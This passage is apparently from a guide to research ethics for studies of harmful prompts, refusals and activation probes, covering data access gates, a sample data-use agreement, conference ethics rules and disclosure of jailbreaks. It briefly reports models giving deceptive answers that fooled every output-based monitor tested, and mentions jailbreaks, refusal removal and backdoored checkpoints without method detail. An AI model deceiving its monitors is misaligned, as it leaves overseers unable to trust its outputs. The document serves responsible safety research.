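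A dataset's licence can be uncertain. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* lists CySecBench under CC BY 4.0, not MIT. Both licences allow redistribution, so the difference may have little effect, but a team should check the repository. The same review found no explicit licence on the main public pages of five of its thirteen collections. The lack of a licence does not imply permission, because copyright normally applies unless the owner grants a licence.

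### Gates around public material

Restricting access to a dataset does not make its prompts secret if they are already public. Young and Moody acknowledge that every prompt in the malicious-code bank had already appeared in an open benchmark. Their comparison set of 388 prompts, which ask for harmful information instead of code, is available only on request, but they point out that researchers can rebuild it from AdvBench with the published labels. The same method would probably recover most of the malicious-code bank, since its labels and processing code will also be public.

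The gate stops casual users from downloading a clean, sorted list in one step. This benefit is small, but so is the inconvenience to honest researchers if someone answers requests promptly. It would be wrong to say that the gate keeps dangerous information out of circulation.

Redaction can fail in the same way. Khatri and colleagues used leftover identifiers to restore the forum posts missing from AEGIS 2.0. The redaction worked if its purpose was to avoid republishing other people's posts, but not if it was meant to keep readers from seeing them.

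To prevent reconstruction, a team also has to remove the identifiers, which makes the work harder to replicate. A reasonable compromise is to replace them with random codes and give the key only to approved users, provided the remaining labels and categories do not identify the prompts by themselves.

There is little evidence about how well access gates work in practice. Dataset papers describe the terms and the request process, but published counts of refused applicants, leaked copies or withdrawn permissions are hard to find. Maintainers could report these figures once a year without naming anyone. Until they do, nobody can say whether a strict gate prevents much more misuse than one that approves requests automatically.

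### What withholding does to replication

Withholding material can protect the public from misuse, but it can also keep others from finding flaws in a weak result. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference.

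An image-recognition paper usually comes with code, weights and a fixed test set. By contrast, a company may report that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts and publish only that percentage. Outsiders would need the prompts, the exact model version, the instructions to the judge and the scoring rules to check it. Companies may publish only a written summary to support claims that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons. Yet governments and companies use such claims to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

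Vishwarupe and colleagues support this with research on measurement errors. One paper they cite found that reported differences between jailbreaks often come from how researchers measured success, not from the quality of the attacks. In another, models gave deceptive answers that fooled every output-based monitor tested. A reader who sees only a final score cannot detect either problem.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also point to Claude Mythos Preview, which they chose because it was among the most cooperative releases available. Anthropic released it in April 2026 with a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and another outside group published their own evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

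Under the proposal, public release would be the default. If publishing something would create a material risk, a confidential panel of five to seven people would usually examine it and publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If confidential review was also impossible, a paper could mention the result as context but could not use it to conclude that a model was safe enough to release.

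The usual objection is that some weapons tests are too sensitive to share. The confidential panel is a fair reply to much of it, since medical ethics boards already examine patients' data without making it public. Another objection is that companies would stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that if a company cannot satisfy even a confidential reviewer, readers learn something about the claim. This is true, but readers wouldn't learn this if the company published the claim on its own website instead.

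A panel also creates new risks. It gives more people access to the most harmful material, and some of the few qualified reviewers work for the companies under review. The proposed safeguards include access logs and a ban on reviewing work by anyone the reviewer has collaborated with in the past five years. Limited capacity is a harder problem, because the first trial would cover at most five papers per conference cycle and nearly every team would still have to make its own arrangements.

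The most useful part of the proposal is that a team that withholds evidence can make a weaker claim, which doesn't require a panel. For example, a team that withholds every completion can report what its annotators decided, but it should not imply that others have been able to verify the resulting compliance rate.

The formal proposal covers papers about very large models or certain dangerous capabilities, so the example study would probably fall outside it. But the team still faces a smaller version of the same conflict. Because anyone can produce similar completions with Olmo 3 and the team's code, withholding the originals protects people less and hinders replication less. The exact text matters mainly to someone who wants to check the annotators' work, because a rerun on different hardware may produce different words.

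### The example team's release

The team can release most of its work openly and needs restrictions for only one file.

| File | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt list | Open, as identifiers and labels | Readers can get the text from the original benchmarks |
| Completions | On request, except any with usable instructions for weapons, which the team withholds | Others may need the exact words to check the verdicts |
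| Verdicts | Open, without the annotators' names | They support the reported agreement and compliance rates |
| Activations | No release | Anyone can recompute them from the public model and prompts |
| Probe | Open | It is the main result and guards no live service |
| Code | Open | It contains the settings needed to repeat the study |
| Altered checkpoints | None to release | The team made none |

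The paper should say how many completions the team withheld and why. The following statement covers the rest:

> These terms apply to the answers Olmo 3 generated to harmful prompts in our study, and to any file from which someone could recover their text. Our code, probe, verdicts and prompt list are available separately under the Apache 2.0 licence. (1) You may use the answers to check our annotators' verdicts, test methods of judging harmful text, or study how models refuse. Ask us in writing before using them for anything else. (2) You do not need a university post, but you must prove your identity and name a person or organisation that will answer for your conduct. Tell us your research question, why the verdicts alone cannot answer it, who will read the answers and how you will store them. We will reply within 15 working days and send only the answers you need. (3) Do not share the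 answers with anyone you did not name in your request. You may publish short extracts that contain no personal information or usable instructions for causing harm. (4) Do not use the answers to make a model more willing or able to help people cause harm, through training or any other method. If your research requires such a model, get our written permission first and do not release it. (5) Keep the answers encrypted, and do not send them to an online service unless we have approved it. Warn all readers about the content and let them stop at any time. (6) Delete every copy within 12 months, or by our own deletion date if that is earlier, and confirm this in writing. If we ask you to delete a particular answer, do so within seven days. We may end your access if you break these terms. (7) Report any leak or misuse to our shared research address within 24 hours. If nobody replies, contact the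 university's research data office. You and the person or organisation answering for you must sign these terms before we send the file.

The university's contracts office should approve the wording and sign for the university. A signature is particularly important here because text written entirely by a machine generally has no copyright under American law. The team might therefore be unable to enforce a copyright licence, but a signed agreement can bind the people who accept it.

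The team can fully enforce the second clause, because it controls the file until it approves a request. It can check published extracts and complain to the journal or conference if they break the third clause. If it can prove that a user shared the file, it can end that user's access, inform their employer and, in principle, sue for breach of contract. A university is unlikely to go to court over 200 completions, so informing the employer is probably the more realistic threat.

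The other duties depend mostly on the recipient's honesty. The team can demand written confirmation of deletion, but it cannot inspect every backup. It will rarely see whether a reader received a warning, and it would struggle to prove that somebody used a few hundred short texts to train a model. The agreement also does not bind a stranger who finds a leaked copy, because they never signed it. The team should therefore share only completions it could tolerate being leaked, however trustworthy the applicant seems.

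## Reporting the ethics in a paper and passing the venue's review

A conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good its science is. The example team should read its intended conference's rules before running the experiment, because it cannot meet some of them afterwards. If the team finds a serious flaw in a model, for example, it may have to tell the developer before submitting the paper.

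### The appendix at USENIX Security

USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer security conferences, set unusually detailed ethics rules for its 2026 edition. Every submission needed an appendix titled "Ethical Considerations", which could be up to one page long and didn't count towards the 13-page limit for the main text. The chairs could reject a paper without review if this appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

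Unless the authors justified another approach, the appendix had to contain a stakeholder analysis, which has five parts:

1. **Stakeholders.** List everyone the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves. Say how the experiment may have affected each of them, and how publication may affect them.
2. **Principles.** State the ethical principles applied. USENIX suggests starting with the four in *The Menlo Report*.
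3. **Harms.** Include tangible harms, such as financial loss or exposure to disturbing text. Also include violations of rights, such as studying data that people expected to stay private, even if nobody suffers a tangible harm.
4. **Mitigations.** Describe what the team did to reduce each harm, and which harms remain.
5. **Decisions.** Explain why the team decided to do the research and, separately, why it decided to publish.

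A team may be justified in doing research but not in publishing it. For example, it may have good reason to test whether a new jailbreak works, then find that it works so well that publishing the details would be reckless. USENIX tells authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. Principles can also conflict. Weighing harms against benefits might favour studying real users' conversations, while respect for persons might rule it out. The authors then have to explain their choice and defend any assumptions about how likely each outcome was.

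*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can help authors list their stakeholders. It separates direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or run the systems under study, from indirect ones, who are affected only by its consequences. In the example study, the direct stakeholders are the two annotators, the researcher who reads the completions, and the Allen Institute, which made Olmo 3. The indirect ones include users of any chatbot that later uses the probe, whose harmless questions may be blocked, and attackers, who could study the probe to learn how to evade it. The guide recommends going through the list when the team sets its goals and again when it settles the detailed design.

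USENIX does not accept IRB approval as a substitute for this analysis, because it does not expect IRBs to know security research or the field's norms. Authors who have no access to an IRB should say so. Authors also cannot justify a procedure just by pointing to earlier papers that used it, because small differences between studies can matter and an experiment's benefits shrink once somebody has published the result. For example, repeating a published jailbreak demonstration produces as much harmful text as the original but teaches researchers much less.

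USENIX requires authors to describe the risks to the people who did the work and to show that the most junior team members could make decisions that were right for them. This is particularly relevant to teams that handle harmful prompts. If the research caused harm that nobody foresaw, authors are expected to report it and describe any remedy. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then advise others on how to avoid it.

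A second compulsory appendix, "Open Science", lists the files that reviewers need to check the results. Authors must make these available when they submit, or explain why they can't. The example team plans to release its completions only to people who sign an agreement, but reviewers can't sign without giving their names, and reviewers and authors are not supposed to learn each other's names. The team could explain the restriction and give reviewers anonymous copies of the code, probe and verdicts.

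USENIX changed its rules again for 2027 and now only "strongly encourages" a labelled ethics section. It expects established research methods to need little analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and USENIX can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. Under these rules, the basic version of the example study might need only a few sentences, but the version with 200 completions and paid annotators needs a proper section.

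### How the rules differ elsewhere

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares six security conferences' rules for 2026. All six reserved the right to reject a paper over its ethics, but only USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required all authors to include a titled ethics section. Two of the others gave authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

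The table compares the venues most likely to receive work on harmful prompts. ACM CCS is another of the four leading security conferences, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing.

| Venue | What authors provide | Who examines the ethics | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | A one-page appendix, from everyone | Reviewers, with a committee for flagged papers | Rejection, possibly before review |
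| USENIX Security 2027 | A labelled section, strongly encouraged | Reviewers | Rejection |
| ACM CCS 2026 | An appendix, if the work raises concerns | Reviewers and the chairs of each subject track | Rejection, before review if a required appendix is missing |
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist, from everyone | Reviewers, then ethics reviewers for flagged papers | Usually advice, rarely rejection |
| ACL conferences | A checklist, from everyone, and an optional ethics section | Reviewers, then ethics reviewers for flagged papers | Requests for changes, or rejection |

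ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* lists human subjects, user data and the analysis of real-world vulnerabilities as examples of work that needs the appendix, and tells authors to include one if in doubt. It describes IRB approval as neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. It refers authors to the USENIX rules for 2026 for detailed guidance, so those rules still matter even though USENIX has relaxed them.

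NeurIPS treats ethics review mainly as advice. Its compulsory checklist covers reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Recent versions have included questions about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse, licences for existing data and pay for crowdworkers. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that authors deserve credit for being open about possible harms.

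If a reviewer flags a paper, ethics reviewers comment on its risks and suggest improvements, and the authors can reply. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases. NeurIPS reports that when this happened in the past, the authors received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. Authors may be franker in their statements because admitting a problem is less risky than under a system that threatens rejection. However, a serious problem gets no specialist attention if nobody flags it.

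The NeurIPS code of ethics also has rules that apply to this research. Authors must pay annotators at least the local minimum hourly rate. If they release a model with a high risk of misuse, they must do so under controls, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. The code also prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this might exclude any new jailbreak that a criminal could use, but the code evidently allows such work if authors handle it properly, because it includes guidance for papers that expose a security flaw.

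The ACL checklist has more questions about data and annotators. Authors state where the paper discusses its risks, whether their use of each dataset fits its licence and intended purpose, and how they checked for offensive content or personal details. If people labelled the data, authors also report the full instructions, including any warnings, and give details of recruitment, pay, consent and ethics review. The example team could copy most of these answers from its handling plan.

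NeurIPS or an ACL conference would probably suit the example study better than USENIX Security, which may reject machine-learning papers without clear relevance to the security of computer systems. USENIX Security also requires papers on the security of machine learning to specify an attacker and how the attack would work in practice. The team could still draft its ethics statement around the five parts of the 2026 USENIX appendix, since it is easier to shorten a full analysis for another venue than to extend a thin one.

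### When to tell the model's developer

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. In its 2026 rules, USENIX expects authors to report a vulnerability as soon as they find it. The conference may reject a paper if its authors haven't done so by the time they submit and have no convincing ethical reason for the delay. NeurIPS tells authors to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) recommends contacting the developer 60 to 90 days before publication.

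Disclosure is harder with language models than with ordinary software because fixing a flaw can require expensive retraining, whereas a software bug may take only a few lines of code to fix. Lent and colleagues argue that a report is still worthwhile because it lets users decide whether to accept the risk. For models from small organisations, they suggest emailing the model's authors or opening an issue on the page that hosts the model. These issues are often public, so email is better if the report contains a working attack.

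None of these rules defines what counts as a vulnerability when the result concerns activations. A reasonable test is whether the finding would help someone cause harm that the developer or someone else could still prevent.

| Finding | Report before publication? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A probe tells harmful prompts from harmless ones | No | It exposes no weakness |
| A company's live monitor misses a whole class of harmful requests | Yes, to the company | Attackers could use the gap, and the company can close it |
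| Studying activations leads to a new jailbreak | Yes, to the developer and any company whose hosted model it also affects | The prompt works for people who have no access to activations |
| Removing a well-known pattern from activations stops an open-weight model refusing | Usually not | The method is public, and the developer cannot change downloaded copies |
| The same removal defeats a safeguard designed to resist it | Yes, to the developer | The developer may be relying on that safeguard in its next release |
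| A published checkpoint contains a backdoor | Yes, at once, to the publisher and the hosting site | The site can warn users or take the file down |
| A service exposes activations or token scores that reveal users' prompts | Yes, to the service | It can stop exposing them |

If a technique is already widely known, the team usually has no reason to delay the paper. The results may still be new to a model's developer, who might believe that the latest release resists an old jailbreak. Sending the developer a short message with the model version, the prompt and the success rate takes a few minutes. The paper can then cite the technique's original publication and give the date of the message.

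The team doesn't need to report the example study's main result, but it might need to report some of the completions. If Olmo 3 writes usable instructions for a weapon, the team should tell the Allen Institute the same day, describing the type of request but holding back the text until both sides agree on a secure way to send it.

Reporting a jailbreak to a company can also put the researchers at risk. If they tested it without permission, they have probably admitted to breaking the company's usage policy and could lose their account. USENIX's 2026 rules do not forbid such experiments, but authors must at least have assessed the risks of breaking the terms and concluded that doing so was appropriate. They may leave some of the details out of the paper. Getting written authorisation before the experiment avoids the problem.

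### What published papers report

Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026, each presenting an AI agent that carries out cyberattacks to test a system's defences. Of these, 20 (37%) had a titled ethics section and 17 more discussed ethics elsewhere. None reported IRB review, though one mentioned an ethical screening that found the study did not need it. Happe and Cito judged that review might have been appropriate for nine others. They included four of those nine only because the agent reached a dedicated test machine over the public internet, where an accident could affect strangers.

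Nine papers (17%) described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer. Three papers did report contacting developers about dangerous abilities they had observed. The only paper that found a new vulnerability in conventional software reported it to the vendor. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers now see a jailbreak as a routine step in building an agent rather than a finding to report. This seems plausible. Many of the bypasses may have been too familiar to interest a developer, but developers can't know which ones still work if nobody reports them.

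The audit also found that 31 papers (57%) acknowledged that criminals could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI agents. By contrast, 49 papers (91%) explained how the researchers had protected their own laboratory. The share with countermeasures rises to 70% on Happe and Cito's most generous reading, which also counts general security advice and never releasing the program.

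Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on attacks against language-processing models and defences against them. Of these, 41 (51%) did not discuss ethics, and none declared a coordinated disclosure. Many of the papers covered attacks on older models such as Google's BERT, or on models the researchers had trained themselves, so disclosure would often have had little point. But the papers on newer commercial models did not mention disclosure either. Authors also disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Some who had built defences considered misuse impossible, while others warned that attackers could study a defence to get round it.

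Both audits measure what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that published ethics sections leave out many of the discussions authors may have had, so an omission does not prove that the researchers failed to contact the developer. Neither audit looked specifically at activation studies, where there is often less to disclose.

Papers more consistently fail to weigh harms against benefits. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that the security papers they reviewed focused on board approval, the protection of human subjects and disclosure, and seldom weighed harms against benefits. In Happe and Cito's sample, only four of the 54 papers explicitly weighed the two and stated a decision. Most of those papers appeared before the 2026 rules required this, so the figure cannot show whether the requirement works.

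### Whether compulsory statements change conduct

Compulsory statements change what authors write. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior and half junior. When USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in every submission in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. This figure presumably covers rejections before full review, since these conferences eventually reject most papers. It shows that many authors missed a new rule, but it is not evidence of how they had treated anyone.

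The best evidence that requiring an ethics section affects conduct comes from interviews with researchers. More than half of those interviewed said that writing the section helped them reflect on their work. One had thought harder about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. Requiring the section of everyone also reaches authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them, and one interviewee said that these authors' papers cause the most problems.

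Other interviewees described writing the ethics section as more like filling in a form. Two junior researchers said they had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher warned that strict enforcement could backfire, just as complicated password rules lead people to reuse passwords. Half of the interviewees complained that the same conference changes its guidelines nearly every year. One had seen a leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

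Reviewers see only finished work, so a compulsory ethics statement can make the experiment itself safer only if researchers have the requirement in mind while they plan. USENIX seemed to recognise this in 2025, when it required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but did not require them to follow its guidelines exactly.

Happe and Cito are sceptical of the 2026 rules because authors can satisfy most of them by naming stakeholders and possible harms, so papers may go on recognising dangers without reducing them. Their data only partly supports this. Papers that acknowledged misuse were much more likely to offer defenders some help, counting general advice (52% against 9%). For concrete countermeasures the figures were 23% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Careful authors may also be more likely both to acknowledge misuse and to help defenders, without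 one causing the other.

On this evidence, compulsory statements have greatly changed the wording of papers, but their effect on conduct is unknown and probably small. They are more likely to change conduct if venues ask about specific actions, such as when the authors told the developer, whether annotators could stop without losing pay, and which files the team withheld. Authors who expect these questions have a reason to act before submitting, and lying about a fact is riskier than insincerely claiming to have weighed the benefits. Happe and Cito similarly want venues to ask what concrete steps prevent harm and what harm the authors accept.

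The interview study recommends keeping the sections compulsory, with clear exceptions for authors who answer a few short questions and certify that nothing applies. This is a sensible compromise, because someone running a basic activation study would need only a few minutes but would still have to check whether the prompts came from real people.

USENIX's change for 2027 could help show whether the compulsory appendix had an effect. Researchers could compare the share of jailbreak papers in 2026 and 2027 whose authors contacted developers before submitting. If the share stays the same, either the appendix made little difference or authors have kept the habit without the rule, so the comparison should continue for several years.

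### A weak statement and a strong one

Both statements describe the 200-completion version of the example study, and their results are invented. The numbers mark passages that a reviewer might challenge.

The weak statement:

> (1) Our university's IRB approved this study. (2) We used public datasets and ran our own model locally, so there is no risk to the public. (3) Analysing activations is safer than generating harmful text. (4) Following previous work, we also collected some model responses to validate our labels. (5) We warned our annotators that the material might be offensive. (6) We will share our data with researchers on request. (7) Our work will make AI safer, and its benefits clearly outweigh any harms.

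A reviewer would object to every sentence:

1. This is untrue, because the IRB only found the study outside its remit.
2. The Allen Institute made the model, and running it locally does not remove the risk that its answers leak.
3. This is a fair claim for a study that stops at activations, but this one generated text.
4. How many responses did the team collect, how many were harmful, and why did it need them? Previous work does not answer this.
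5. Could the annotators refuse, skip items or stop without losing pay? Did anyone on the team read the material too?
6. Which data, on what terms, and does it include instructions for weapons?
7. Who benefits and who might suffer? The statement gives no separate reason for publishing.

The strong statement:

> (1) This study affects annotators, our team, chatbot users and people whom misuse could harm. (2) Activations alone cannot show whether Olmo 3 complies, so we generated 200 answers on an offline machine. Annotators marked 31 as harmful. (3) Our IRB decided the study was outside its remit. (4) Two annotators and one researcher read the answers after a specific warning, and could skip answers or stop without losing pay. Some distress remains possible. (5) We proceeded because better monitoring could prevent serious harm and a smaller sample would have been too imprecise. (6) We are publishing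 the probe because others need it to check our results, although it may flag harmless requests and help attackers practise evasion. (7) Two answers contained usable weapons instructions. We told the Allen Institute that day and are withholding both. The other answers are available under signed terms.

A careful reviewer could still press the team on several points:

- **Passage 1** names no ethical principles, which the 2026 USENIX rules require. The full page allows room for them.
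- **Passage 4** does not say whether the researcher was a student who might have found it hard to refuse, or how many items the annotators skipped. If they skipped the worst answers, 31 is too low.
- **Passage 5** needs a number. With 200 answers, the team knows the compliance rate to within about 5 percentage points, and with 100 it would have been about 7. The reviewer may doubt that the extra precision justified 100 more answers.
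- **Passage 6** should state how often the probe flags harmless requests.
- **Passage 7** does not say who judged the instructions usable. Computer scientists may have missed others. The reviewer might also ask why the study needed weapons requests at all, if fraud and harassment would have served.

The team should answer these points in the paper instead of waiting for the reviews. If it has to reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, it should not include a completion as evidence, because the conference publishes the discussion of every accepted paper.
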